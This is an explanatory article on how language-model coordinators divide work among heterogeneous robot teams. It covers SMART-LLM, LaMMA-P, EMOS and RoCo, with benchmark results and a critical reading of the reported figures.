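# One language instruction for a team of different robots: how a language-model coordinator divides the work, and how it fails

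## What does it mean to give one instruction to a team of different robots?

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work together, for instance in a warehouse or a disaster area. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for building one: several simple robots can cost less than a single versatile one, and the others can often make up for a robot that breaks down. Roboticists call a team heterogeneous when its robots differ in body, sensors, skills or limits such as reach and payload. For example, a drone can look into a dense forest that a ground vehicle cannot enter, but the ground vehicle can carry a heavier load.

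People used to have to break a job into pieces for such a team, in a form that the robots' software accepted. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of that work. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to interpret a request and write a plan or code. In the simplest arrangement, a person gives the whole team one request in ordinary language (the instruction), and a language model (the coordinator) divides it into pieces of work and assigns them to the robots.

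Suppose an office has a wheeled robot with an arm, a floor-cleaning robot and a camera drone, and someone types "Get the meeting room ready". The instruction includes no details about cups, chairs or crumbs, so something has to supply them before any robot can move.

### What the language model contributes

A language model mainly helps by filling such gaps. *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) uses the instruction "Closing the laptop and watching TV in a dimly lit room", which does not mention turning off the lights. A planner needs outside knowledge to add that step, and a language model has much of this knowledge because it has learned from a great deal of text. Engineers also cannot list every request in advance. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of emergency responders, who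 are not roboticists, wanting to know whether anyone is still on Main Street.

The coordinator usually assigns skills from a library, such as "go to" and "pick up", rather than issuing motor commands. Li and colleagues distinguish task planning (what each robot should do) from motion planning (paths without collisions) and low-level control (commands to the motors). Kannan and colleagues assume that engineers have already built every skill, or that a program can call it through an interface. In the system of Mendoza and colleagues, the "go to" skill takes the name of a region and sends the robot there, while a separate "inspect" skill reports what is there. The coordinator chooses the skill and the region, and other software finds the route.

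Speed is one reason for this split. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, cite GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, whose image-and-language part runs 10 times a second while the part that produces movements runs 120 times a second. Helix, another humanoid system, controls its joints at kilohertz rates. Accuracy is another reason. When GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to plan collision-free paths for eight agents by itself, Li and colleagues found that it succeeded in 20% of cases on a map with rooms and in none in a maze. That result is old, but designers have kept the division of labour. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, still pass all movement to a dedicated path planner in their simulated fleet of twenty robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) likewise pairs a reasoning model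 with a separate vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words into robot movements. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the reasoning models in that series have since come to orchestrate such action models.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the task planning the language model should do. *NSDL* (2026) argues that, at least for small models that plan from images, the model should learn only the decisions that depend on reading the scene, and ordinary computation can supply the prerequisites, handoffs and timing. Mendoza and colleagues also don't let the model make the final assignment. Their coordinator writes the subtasks and their order. A program then checks that each skill exists, that its inputs fit and that each named place is on the map. Finally, a linear program, a standard optimisation method, matches subtasks to ground robots by travel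 and completion time.

Checks of this kind catch malformed plans, but a well-formed plan can still be wrong. Tuzov and colleagues selected 13 simulation runs with a language model in charge. In three of them, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had a carrier. Both assignments were valid under the plan format. All three runs still finished their tasks, so the error only wasted a trip. In another session, the operator asked for a column of robots, but the plan lined them up side by side and still passed the structural check. Li and colleagues warn more generally that if the model's description of the job is plausible but mistaken, the solver that uses it will find the best solution to the wrong problem.

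### The four phases of planning

The standard vocabulary of multi-robot planning predates language models. *Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Rizk, Awad and Tunstel, 2019) divides the work into four phases.

Decomposition divides the instruction into subtasks and orders them in time. A subtask is a piece of work for one robot or a group, and its subgoal is the state of the world it should bring about. For example, the subgoal of "vacuum the floor" is a floor without crumbs.

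Coalition formation assembles a group of robots, or coalition, for a subtask that no robot can do alone. Kannan and colleagues assign a subtask to a single robot if that robot has every skill the subtask requires. If no robot does, the planner looks for a group whose combined skills cover the list. Robots' limits also matter, because a robot that can pick things up may still need help with a heavy box.

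Allocation decides which robot or coalition does each subtask. Execution is the physical work, including the motion planning and control that it requires.

When Rizk and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, they found a few systems that automated coalition formation, allocation and execution together, but none that automated all four phases. People usually did the decomposition. In Swarmanoid, a forerunner of the office team, flying robots with cameras, gripping robots and wheeled robots worked together to find and retrieve an object. A human designer had split the job so that each subtask suited exactly one type of robot, so there was nothing left to allocate. Kannan and colleagues do credit one earlier system with automating all four phases, but it used an older kind of neural network for sequences and needed extensive demonstrations of specific tasks as training data.

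### Allocation before language models

Allocation had good mathematics long before 2023. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, give each pair of robot and task a utility score:

U = Q − C

Here Q is the expected quality of the result and C is the expected cost in resources such as power, both on the same scale. The score is zero if the robot cannot do the task or if C is at least as large as Q. A robot with quality 20 and cost 10 scores 10, as does one with quality 15 and cost 5, so the planner ranks them equally.

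With several robots and tasks, the planner looks for the assignment with the highest total score, weighted by each task's priority. Taking the best match first can lower the total. Suppose robot A scores 10 for a delivery and 9 for a patrol, while robot B scores 8 and 2, and both tasks have equal priority. Giving A the delivery leaves B with the patrol, for a total of 12. Giving A the patrol and B the delivery brings the total to 17. When each task needs only one robot and the tasks are assigned once, this is the optimal assignment problem from operations research, and exact methods solve it.

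An auction reaches a similar result by exchanging messages. Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, built an auction system called MURDOCH that approximates the best overall use of the robots' resources. *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) describes the steps of such an auction. An auctioneer robot broadcasts the task, and each capable robot bids its estimated utility, which is the negative of its cost. A busy robot bids negative infinity, which rules it out. The robot with the highest bid gets the task.

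Open-RMF, open-source software for coordinating robots from several manufacturers, also uses bidding. According to the Open Source Robotics Foundation's *Tasks in RMF*, a dispatcher announces each request, the software for each fleet returns a cost if it can handle the job, and the dispatcher awards the task by a rule such as lowest cost or earliest finish. The standard task types are cleaning, delivery and driving back and forth between places.

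"Get the meeting room ready" is none of these, so someone must turn it into tasks that the software recognises before the bidding can start. OSRF's *Supporting a new Task in RMF* divides a delivery into five phases: drive to the pick-up point, take the load, drive to the drop-off point, put the load down, and return. A person can compose a new kind of task from such phases by writing the sequence into a structured message. According to OSRF, even the standard cleaning task needs preparation. Someone must list the points the robot will drive through, so that the software can estimate the drain on the robot's resources, and must configure the fleet to accept cleaning jobs, or the fleet will not bid on them.

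Hand-written rules are also hard to extend. A programmer can easily write one that makes a cleaning robot pause and move aside when it meets a delivery robot in a corridor, but OSRF acknowledges that it is difficult to cover many situations and robots that do not exist yet. Gerkey and Matarić's scores are limited too, because their analysis assumes that tasks are independent and need no particular order. The formulas carry over from one job to the next, but for each new kind of job engineers must define the tasks, estimate how well each robot would do them and what resources it would use, and often write rules about order, which is work that a language model might save.

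### Who makes the plan

In central planning, one language model chooses the subtasks or actions of all the robots, as in SMART-LLM. A single planner can take the whole job into account. But Li and colleagues warn that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck as the team grows, and that its failure can stop every robot.

In dialogue planning, each robot has its own language-model agent, and the agents agree on a plan by exchanging messages. RoCo, a system for robot arms, works this way. One agent can lead the conversation, as in *D-VLC* (2026), where one robot's agent proposes a division of the work and the others review it.

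In hybrid planning, a central model and the robots' own models make the plan together. In COHERENT, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, a central model assigns subgoals and each robot's agent reports whether its subgoal is feasible.

### The meeting-room team

In any arrangement, the planner needs a capability description, the text or data that lists what each robot can do. In D-VLC, the description gives the robot's type, its sensors, its ability to handle objects, and the actions it supports. A sample file in OSRF's *User-defined Custom Tasks in RMF Task* describes a floor-cleaning robot by its size, battery and speed, with cleaning switched on and delivery switched off. The three robots in the office team all carry cameras, and their description could look like this, with invented figures.

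| Robot | Skills | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot with an arm | go to, pick up, put down, push a chair | lifts 2 kg, holds one object at a time, camera sits below table height |
| Floor-cleaning robot | go to, vacuum an area, return to dock | cannot move objects, misses crumbs around chair legs |
| Camera drone | fly to, inspect from above, return to charger | carries nothing, flies for 12 minutes per charge |

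The room has one table and eight chairs. Used cups stand on the table, and the office calendar, which the coordinator can read, lists eight participants for the next meeting. One reasonable plan is:

1. The drone flies over the room and records the positions of cups, chairs and litter.
2. The drone and the arm robot clear the table together. The drone's pictures show where each cup stands, and the arm robot moves the cups to a trolley in the corridor.
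3. The arm robot picks up any litter too large for the vacuum and pushes the chairs to the wall, while the drone recharges.
4. The cleaning robot vacuums the floor. Meanwhile the arm robot takes the cups from the trolley to the kitchen, one at a time.
5. After the cleaning robot has returned to its dock, the arm robot pushes eight chairs to the table.
6. The drone photographs the room, and the coordinator compares the pictures with the subgoals: a clear table, a clean floor and eight chairs in place.

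Step 2 needs a coalition because clearing the table takes a view from above and a gripper, and no single robot has both. The plan contains the main kinds of constraint that Nguyen and colleagues list under coordination. The arm robot stays out of the room while the cleaner works, so the two never occupy the same space (exclusion). The chairs must reach the wall before the vacuuming starts (precedence). In step 2, the drone must be overhead while the arm robot reaches for a cup (synchronization). All of this depends on a shared state, a record of the world and of progress that shows, for example, whether the cleaner has really finished.

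A plan like this can fail in four ways. First, the robots may interpret the goal differently. The arm robot's model may interpret "ready" as chairs around the table, while the cleaner's model interprets it as an empty floor. Second, their subgoals can conflict even when they agree on the goal, as when the arm robot pushes chairs back to the table across a floor that the cleaner is still vacuuming. Third, one planning error can spread. If the coordinator copies six participants from the calendar instead of eight, the arm robot sets out six chairs, the drone counts six, and the coordinator reports success. Fourth, all the robots can make the same mistake because their cameras feed the same vision model. For example, that model may label a signed contract on the floor as litter every time a robot looks at it.

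## How does a single language model divide the work among the robots?

The simplest way to do central planning is with prompts alone. SMART-LLM works this way, which is one reason researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026. *PerceptTwin* (2026), a system that checks robot plans against a reconstruction of the scene, adopted SMART-LLM because it consists only of a language model and carefully written prompts.

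Kannan and colleagues send the model three prompts. Each contains a few solved examples for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting, so the model needs no extra training. Each prompt after the first includes the model's previous reply, and the last reply is a program that names a robot for every action. The robots have no language models of their own.

### From instruction to program

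The decomposition prompt lists the objects in the environment, every skill a robot in the system might have, and five solved examples, followed by the instruction. The model returns the subtasks, the actions in each, and their order in time. It has no information about individual robots yet, so its plan can include switching off a lamp but not which robot will do it.

For coalition formation, the prompt contains that plan and a list of the available robots with their skills. Its examples cover a robot that can do a subtask alone, several robots that together have the necessary skills, and a robot that has the right skill but needs a helper because it can't lift enough weight. The model returns a "coalition policy", a set of statements about which robots have the skills for each subtask and how others can supply what is missing.

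The allocation prompt combines the plan and the policy with four more examples, and the model returns the finished program. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, and each call in it starts one of the robots' ready-made skills.

The prompts are written in Python, partly because the model then replies in Python, which an interpreter can run directly. Language models have also learned from large amounts of code on the internet, and Kannan and colleagues argue that the fixed syntax makes a prompt easier for a model to interpret. The prompts list skills and objects in Python dictionaries, which use fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) than full sentences. Comments in plain English explain each step of the examples.

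The rule for choosing robots is a statement about sets. Let T be the set of skills that a subtask needs and S the set of skills that a robot has. The robot qualifies if

T ⊆ S

which means that every skill in T is also in S. If no robot qualifies, the planner needs a team of Q robots whose skills cover T jointly:

T ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_Q

No program in SMART-LLM enforces this condition. The condition defines a correct answer, which the model has to reach by following the examples. It leaves out physical limits such as payload, which the model has to consider separately.

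### Two worked examples

Kannan and colleagues illustrate the method with the instruction "turn off the desk and floor light and watch TV", which three robots carry out. Suppose that robots 1 and 2 can go to an object and switch it off, while robot 3 can go to an object and switch it on. (These skill lists are invented to keep the example short.) Decomposition gives three subtasks:

| Subtask | Skills needed (T) | Robots that qualify |
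|---|---|---|
| Switch off the desk lamp | GoToObject, SwitchOff | 1 and 2 |
| Switch off the floor lamp | GoToObject, SwitchOff | 1 and 2 |
| Switch on the television | GoToObject, SwitchOn | 3 |

Each subtask has at least one robot that can do it alone, so the team needs no coalition. A simplified version of the final program could look like this:

```python
def switch_off(robot, lamp):
    GoToObject(robot, lamp)
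    SwitchOff(robot, lamp)

# The lamps do not depend on each other: work in parallel.
a = Thread(target=switch_off, args=(robot1, "DeskLamp"))
b = Thread(target=switch_off, args=(robot2, "FloorLamp"))
a.start(); b.start()
a.join(); b.join()

# Both lamps are off: now watch TV.
GoToObject(robot3, "Television")
SwitchOn(robot3, "Television")
```

A thread is part of a program that runs alongside other parts, and "join" makes the program wait until a thread has finished. The two lamps therefore go off at about the same time, and robot 3 then sets out for the television.

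If only robot 1 can switch things off, both lamps need the same robot and the parallel plan no longer works. *IMR-LLM* (2026), a planner for industrial robots, points out that SMART-LLM sets the schedule during decomposition, before it has chosen any robots. The allocation step then has to reschedule the lamps one after the other. *IMR-LLM* first builds a graph of which operations depend on which, then uses it to allocate robots.

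A better example of a coalition comes from an instruction on the project page of Kannan and colleagues: "Microwave a plate containing an egg and a tomato". All three robots can go to an object. Beyond that, robot 1 can only open and close things, robot 2 can only switch them on and off, and robot 3 can only pick them up and put them down. To heat the plate, the team has to open the microwave, put the plate in, close the door and switch the microwave on. Only the three robots together have all these skills. However, the skill sets contain no spatial information, so the condition doesn't account for robot 1 having to move away from the open door before robot 3 can reach inside.

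### The household test

Kannan and colleagues tested the planner in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms in which the same action always has the same result. Their benchmark has 36 instructions for teams of one to four robots, in four classes. The six elemental tasks need only one robot. In the eight simple tasks, there are several objects and every robot has every skill. In the 14 compound tasks, the robots are specialised, but each subtask suits one of them. The eight complex tasks require robots to combine their skills or strength on a subtask. The examples in the prompts came from other tasks and floor plans.

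Five measures describe each run:

- Executability is the share of planned actions that the robots can carry out, whether or not they help.
- Goal condition recall is the share of required end conditions that hold after the run, such as "the lamp is off".
- Task completion is 1 if all the end conditions hold, and 0 otherwise.
- Robot utilization compares the number of handovers from one group of robots to the next with the number in a reference solution. It is 1 if they match and 0 if there are as many handovers as subtasks.
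- Success is 1 only if all the end conditions hold and robot utilization is also 1.

A run can therefore complete the task and still not count as a success. If robot 2 waits for robot 1 to finish with the desk lamp before starting on the floor lamp, the room ends up as the person wanted, but the run counts as a failure because of the extra handover. This explains why GPT-4 did worse on simple tasks (0.62) than on complex ones (0.71). It completed all eight simple tasks, but in three of them it made the robots work in sequence when they could have worked in parallel.

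These are the success rates that Kannan and colleagues report, with language models of 2023 and early 2024:

| Planner | Elemental | Simple | Compound | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM with GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SMART-LLM with Claude 3 Opus | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SMART-LLM with Llama 2 (70B) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SMART-LLM with GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
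| GPT-4 decomposition, rule-based allocation | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 decomposition, random allocation | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The two baselines at the bottom use the same decomposition as SMART-LLM, so the comparison is mostly about allocation. On complex tasks the language model's success rate is 0.71, against 0.14 for the rules, but there are only eight such tasks, so one task moves the rate by about 12 points. The published rates match five out of seven and one out of seven, which suggests that one task was left out of the scoring. On compound tasks, 0.69 and 0.57 fit nine successes out of 13 and eight out of 14, so the model's lead there may come from a single task. The complex-task figures for GPT-4 also look inconsistent. Robot utilization is 1.00 and task completion is 0.85, so by the definitions above success should be 0.85 too.

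Kannan and colleagues say that the rules worked well when they only had to match skills, but failed when an object's properties mattered or when robots had to form a team under a special constraint. Engineers could write those constraints into the rules, but they would have to keep adding more for new situations. That is a good reason to think the model saves labour, but the test doesn't show whether it allocates better than rules with the same constraints, because it didn't include such rules.

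Kannan and colleagues also tested the full GPT-4 version with parts of the prompts removed. Across all 36 tasks, the full version had a success rate of 0.75. The rate fell to 0.48 without the line-by-line comments, 0.61 without the short summaries of each example task, and 0.41 without either. Explanations in ordinary language evidently raise the success rate considerably, even when the prompt is code.

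Without the coalition step, success fell to 0.60, with the largest drop on the easiest tasks, from 1.00 to 0.66. All the allocation examples involved teams, so the model assigned several robots to jobs that needed one. With so few examples in the prompt, an unintended pattern in them can change how the planner treats a whole class of tasks.

Results also varied from run to run. Kannan and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on randomly chosen tasks from each class. It succeeded every time on elemental, simple and compound tasks, but its success rate on complex tasks was 0.48 (standard deviation 0.40). Five pass-or-fail results can't average 0.48, so that figure must cover more than one task per run. The 0.71 in the main comparison could have been noticeably higher or lower if the experiment had been repeated.

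### Longer instructions and later planners

In *LaMMA-P*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested SMART-LLM on MAT-THOR, a harder version of the household benchmark. They extended it to 70 tasks: 30 compound tasks with two to four subtasks, 20 complex tasks with six or more, and 20 vague commands that leave out details. With GPT-4o, SMART-LLM succeeded on 70% of the compound tasks, 20% of the complex tasks and none of the vague ones.

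Comparing with 0.71 understates the fall on complex tasks, because Zhang and colleagues count a run as a success once every goal holds, even if the robots worked inefficiently. By that looser standard, Kannan and colleagues' figure for complex tasks was 0.85. The result on vague commands is more troubling, because filling gaps in an instruction is a main reason for using a language model. In those runs the robots could carry out 68% of the planned actions but met only 6% of the goal conditions.

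LaMMA-P, Zhang and colleagues' own planner, still uses a language model to find and allocate the subtasks. The model then describes each robot's subtask in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard format in which every action has preconditions and effects. For example, a robot can pick up an egg only if it is at the egg's location, and afterwards it is holding the egg. A conventional search program, Fast Downward, uses this description to work out the sequence of actions. If it finds no valid plan, the language model tries again. With GPT-4o, the success rates rose to 0.93, 0.77 and 0.45.

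*Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (Kawabe and Takano, 2026) presents a hybrid planning method that keeps the PDDL step but divides the language model's job among three layers of agents. A global agent interprets the instruction and breaks it into subtasks. Below it, one agent for each type of robot distributes the subtasks according to what that type can do. Each robot then has an agent that writes its PDDL problem, which Fast Downward solves. All the agents run on GPT-4o, and each is given only its own part of the job.

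Kawabe and Takano's other change is to have the system edit its own prompts after a failure. In their example, the instruction was to put a tomato in the fridge and turn off the room light. The fridge was closed in the first plan, so the search program rejected the step of putting the tomato inside. The language model criticized the failed plan and used that criticism to add a sentence to the prompt, saying to open the fridge first. Robot 1 then opened the fridge but stayed in front of the door and blocked the way, so the second attempt also failed. After another edit told the robot to move aside, the third attempt worked. The system also stores general versions of these lessons, such as opening any closed container before putting something in it, in a prompt that all agents in the same layer share.

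The hierarchical planner's success rate was 0.95 on compound tasks, 0.84 on complex tasks and 0.60 on vague commands. It was far ahead of SMART-LLM, but only 2, 7 and 15 points ahead of LaMMA-P. The 15-point lead on vague commands amounts to three tasks out of 20. The description seems to imply that the shared prompt carried lessons from one benchmark task to the next. If so, the planner also had a form of practice that the others lacked. Kawabe and Takano took SMART-LLM's scores from Zhang and colleagues rather than rerunning it, and they list its success rate on vague commands as 0.06, while the original has 0.00.

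Their tests of the separate parts are more informative than the ranking. With a single agent in place of the hierarchy, success fell from 0.84 to 0.25. Without any prompt editing, it fell to 0.47, but average planning time also fell, from 173 seconds to 32. Removing only the shared prompt lowered success by 0.04. Kawabe and Takano acknowledge that the hierarchy is fixed in advance, that the planner needs full knowledge of the scene, and that the prompt edits don't always converge quickly or stably.

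All these scores come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a stronger model might close part of the gap between planners. When Zhang and colleagues ran LaMMA-P on a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, its success on complex tasks fell from 0.77 to 0.15. It therefore looks doubtful that the structure of the prompts lets very small models do nearly as well as large ones. Kannan and colleagues had suggested this about smaller models after Llama 2 performed well. *PerceptTwin* also reports very poor results with a small model. In its tests, SMART-LLM's prompts, rewritten for one robot, tended to fail on harder tasks unless the planner received feedback about its mistakes.

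*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such feedback into its own planner, which succeeded in 87.9% of cases across seven scenes with GPT-5. Since the planner differs too, the figure doesn't show how SMART-LLM would do with a newer model. In one example, two trucks have to arrive before a robot arm unloads them, but the language model's first plan starts the driving and the unloading at the same time, an error that an experienced human planner would be unlikely to make.

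Kaitha and Yu (2025), in *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation*, compared a language model with allocation methods that learn by trial and error. They first replicated SMART-LLM to check that the approach was feasible. They then built an allocator that starts by looking for workable assignments and later concentrates on balancing the workload, with checks and retries along the way. It completed 76% of tasks, about the same as two reinforcement-learning methods (73% and 77%), and unlike them it needs no retraining when the requirements change. When the robots had very distinct specialities, it completed 77% of tasks and balanced the work better than the conventional methods.

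### What the planner takes for granted

Besides ready-made skills, SMART-LLM needs an instruction that the team can carry out in its environment and a prompt that lists the relevant objects. In the meeting room, a cup missing from the object list would stay on the table.

Kannan and colleagues tested some tasks for which no robot had the required skills. With GPT-4 and Claude 3, the planner recognised the problem and produced no allocation. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, it assigned the work to robots that couldn't do it. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught this by comparing the skill sets, but SMART-LLM leaves the comparison to the model. Kannan and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran for these cases, so their results don't show how often GPT-4 and Claude 3 would get them right.

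The method also has no separate check on whether the robots should do what the person asks. One test task for *PerceptTwin* has a robot take a bomb to a laptop and set it off. Some of the initial SMART-LLM plans would have detonated the bomb if a separate judge had not intervened.

Kannan and colleagues also tried the planner on a team of physical robots, some flying and some on the ground. For the instruction "patrol the regions", it had to send enough robots to each region, based on the region's size and how much of it each robot could see. Other tasks involved going to objects and photographing them. The prompts still contained only the household examples, none of which involved visibility or photography. Kannan and colleagues report that the planner chose suitable numbers of robots and put the steps in the right order. They give no success rate, so the trials show that the prompts can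 carry over to new skills and real machines, but not how reliably.

### Describing what each robot can do

Any allocation depends on the capability descriptions. In SMART-LLM, each robot has a hand-written list of skills, with limits such as the greatest mass it can pick up. LaMMA-P uses a more formal list, with every action available to a type of robot defined by engineers in PDDL. Zhang and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of their planner with and without these definitions, and it succeeded on 52% of the complex tasks with them and 10% without them. Without the definitions, the language model often gave subtasks to the wrong robots.

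Hand-written descriptions take work and can omit details that matter for a particular job. A list may include "pick up" but not how far the arm extends. *EMOS* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore derives the description from the robot's design file, written in URDF, a common format that lists a robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. These files can run to thousands of lines, and text that long would make the summary worse, so software first reduces the file to its basic structure. A language model then reads this shortened version and describes in words how the robot can move, see and handle objects. To get numerical details, the model calls software that calculates the positions of the robot's parts from its joint angles. This software can map the space the gripper can reach by sampling many arm positions.

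Chen and colleagues call the result a robot resume. Their system, EMOS, is a hybrid like the hierarchical planner. A central model first assigns the subtasks without considering the robots' bodies. Each robot's own agent then compares its subtask with its resume and may write a short program to check distances. If the subtask is not feasible, the agent reports this and the central model reassigns it.

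They tested it in simulated homes with drones, legged robots and wheeled robots with arms, and selected the tasks so that only the right robot could do certain parts. The simulation was generous in other ways. It provided a perfect map, and an object attached itself to the gripper on contact. With GPT-4o, the results over 519 runs were:

| Version of EMOS | Whole tasks completed | Subgoals reached |
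|---|---|---|
| Full resume | 37.8% | 81.3% |
| Resume without numbers | 23.6% | 71.0% |
| Role description written by people | 15.6% | 65.3% |
| No group discussion | 15.2% | 72.5% |

The derived resume did more than twice as well as a human-written description, but most of that 22-point gap comes from measurements, which the human-written description lacked. Without its numbers, the resume lost 14 points and was still 8 points ahead. On tasks that involved moving objects around a single floor, the human-written descriptions did slightly better than the resume without numbers (13.0% against 9.2%), and the full resume reached 28.4%. The measurements matter most when an arm has to reach something. An engineer could presumably copy them into a description by hand, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

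The format of the description may also matter. In a small trial of ten tasks, seven succeeded when the resumes were written in JSON, a structured data format, and three succeeded when the same information was written in ordinary prose.

A description that overstates or understates a robot's abilities can cause problems. If the entry for the office team's arm robot gave its lifting limit as 20 kg instead of 2 kg, a coordinator could assign it a heavy box. Every check that relied on the entry would pass, and the mistake would show up only when the robot tried to lift the box. If the entry gave the limit as 0.2 kg, the coordinator might look for a helper to move a cup, or treat the job as impossible.

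Even a correct description doesn't guarantee a correct assignment, because the language model has to reason from it. Chen and colleagues found that the robots' agents sometimes wrote faulty programs to check their reach. Suppose an arm can reach 1 metre from the robot's centre, and an object is 0.9 metres away horizontally and 0.6 metres higher up. The straight-line distance is

√(0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.08 metres

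so the object is just out of reach. Some of the faulty programs compared only the difference in height with the arm's reach. Since 0.6 is less than 1, such a program would wrongly approve the subtask. Others included a third coordinate that the model had made up. Both errors occurred even when the prompt explained which distances to use, and both led to unsuitable assignments.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed at first, because driving to an object is much easier than handling it. In the full version of EMOS, robots achieved 88% of the subgoals that required reaching an object, but only 57% of those that required moving an object to the right place. Chen and colleagues add that an agent can treat a failed subtask as finished and continue with its plan.

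## How do robots agree on a plan by talking to each other?

The robots in SMART-LLM have no language models of their own and only carry out a finished program. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) instead gives each robot its own agent, GPT-4 with a prompt written for that robot. The agents exchange messages until one of them writes a joint plan. Ordinary software then checks the plan and moves the robots, which are mostly arms around a table.

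The agents plan one step at a time. Each round of discussion produces a plan that gives every robot one subtask, such as picking up an object or waiting. After the robots move, the next round starts with a new description of the table.

Discussion is useful when the robots have different information. In one task, two robots, Chad and Dave, make a sandwich from opposite sides of a table. Each robot's agent knows only about the food on its own side and on the cutting board. If the recipe needs a beef patty and there is none on Chad's side, Chad's agent has to ask Dave's.

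### A round of discussion

Every message takes a separate query to GPT-4, with a prompt in six parts:

1. The task context describes the overall goal.
2. The round history contains the messages and actions of earlier rounds.
3. The agent capability part lists the robot's skills and limits.
4. The communication instruction explains how to answer the other agents and how to format a plan.
5. The current observation describes the scene as this robot knows it, followed by the messages so far in this round.
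6. The plan feedback, when there is any, gives the reasons why an earlier plan failed.

All the robots' prompts follow this template, but the content differs from robot to robot. Functions that Mandi and colleagues wrote by hand turn the state of the simulation into sentences, which the agents receive instead of images.

Each message must end by either passing the discussion on or summarising everyone's actions as a final plan. An agent may write the final plan only after every agent has sent at least one message in that round. Each round also has a message limit, so the discussion always produces a plan.

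This rule ensures that every agent contributes, but not that they agree. In one experiment, the prompt also tells GPT-4 to finish only when everyone's proposal has been approved, but GPT-4 itself judges whether that has happened. The last speaker's summary then becomes the team's plan. If it leaves out another agent's objection, only later checks can catch the problem.

### Five checks and a shared motion planner

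The software tests the plan in a fixed order:

1. Format: can the program read the plan, and does it contain all the required keywords?
2. Task constraints: does each action obey the rules of the task and the limits of the robot?
3. Reachability: can each arm get its gripper to the target? The software answers this with inverse kinematics, which works backwards from a gripper position to the joint angles that would produce it.
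4. Collisions: would the arms hit anything with their joints at those angles?
5. Waypoints: if the task needs a planned path, can the arm reach every point on it without a collision, and are the points evenly spaced?

Each check relies on the ones before it, so testing stops at the first failure. The software adds the reason for the failure to every agent's prompt, and the agents discuss the plan again. If they use up their attempts, the round ends without any robot moving and a new round begins. The run fails if the team hasn't finished the task after a set number of rounds.

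In the Sort Cubes task, seven panels lie in a row. Alice can reach panels 1 to 3, Bob 3 to 5, and Chad 5 to 7. In a prompt that Mandi and colleagues reproduce, a blue square is on panel 7 and belongs on panel 2. The agents had proposed that Chad carry it straight to panel 3, and the software rejected this because something was out of Chad's reach. Alice's agent concluded that Chad couldn't reach the square on panel 7. This was wrong, because Chad had put the square there in the round before. The panel out of his reach was panel 3, but the feedback named only the robot. Once the other cubes are out of the way, the robots could pass the square along, with Chad moving it to panel 5, Bob to panel 3, and Alice to panel 2.

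When a plan passes all the checks, a single motion planner works out the movements of all the arms together. Let X be the set of all possible combinations of the arms' joint angles, and X_ob the combinations that cause a collision. The safe combinations are

X_free = X \ X_ob

and the planner looks for a continuous path through X_free from the arms' current position to one that meets the goal. For a six-joint arm and a seven-joint arm, each point on this path is a list of 13 angles. The planner samples such points at random and connects the safe ones until it reaches the goal, a method called a rapidly exploring random tree.

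In RoCo, the robots use dialogue only to agree on subtasks. Mandi and colleagues centralized motion planning because geometric information is easier to collect and use in one place. The arms then follow the planned paths without correcting them along the way, so a small error can make an arm knock an object over.

GPT-4 can help the motion planner by suggesting waypoints. In tests with a 300-second limit, these suggestions made planning much faster when an arm had to put something down, where collisions are more likely, but made no clear difference when it had to pick something up. On its own, GPT-4 found collision-free paths for three agents through a small three-dimensional grid in 86.7% of 30 runs, with up to five attempts per run. It did worse on a larger grid.

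### Dialogue against a central planner

Mandi and colleagues tested RoCo on six simulated tabletop tasks, which they call RoCoBench. They compared it with a central planner, which was also GPT-4 but planned for all the robots with a single prompt. That prompt contained everything the robots could observe and all their capabilities, and the central planner received the same feedback on failed plans. These are the success rates:

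| Task | What the robots do | Do all agents have the same information? | Dialogue | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort Cubes | Three arms pass cubes along a row of panels | Yes | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Move Rope | Two arms lift a rope over a wall and into a groove | Yes | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Sweep Floor | One arm sweeps cubes into a dustpan that the other holds | No | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Arrange Cabinet | Two arms hold the doors open while a third takes out the cups | No | 0.75 | 0.90 |
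| Make Sandwich | An arm and a humanoid stack food in a set order | No | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Pack Grocery | Two arms put groceries into a bin | Yes | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The simple average is 0.75 for dialogue and 0.81 for the central planner. The 2024 conference version of the paper has the same figures as the 2023 version. The 2023 version emphasises that dialogue sometimes did about as well with less information, while the 2024 version says directly that the central planner did better on four of the six tasks.

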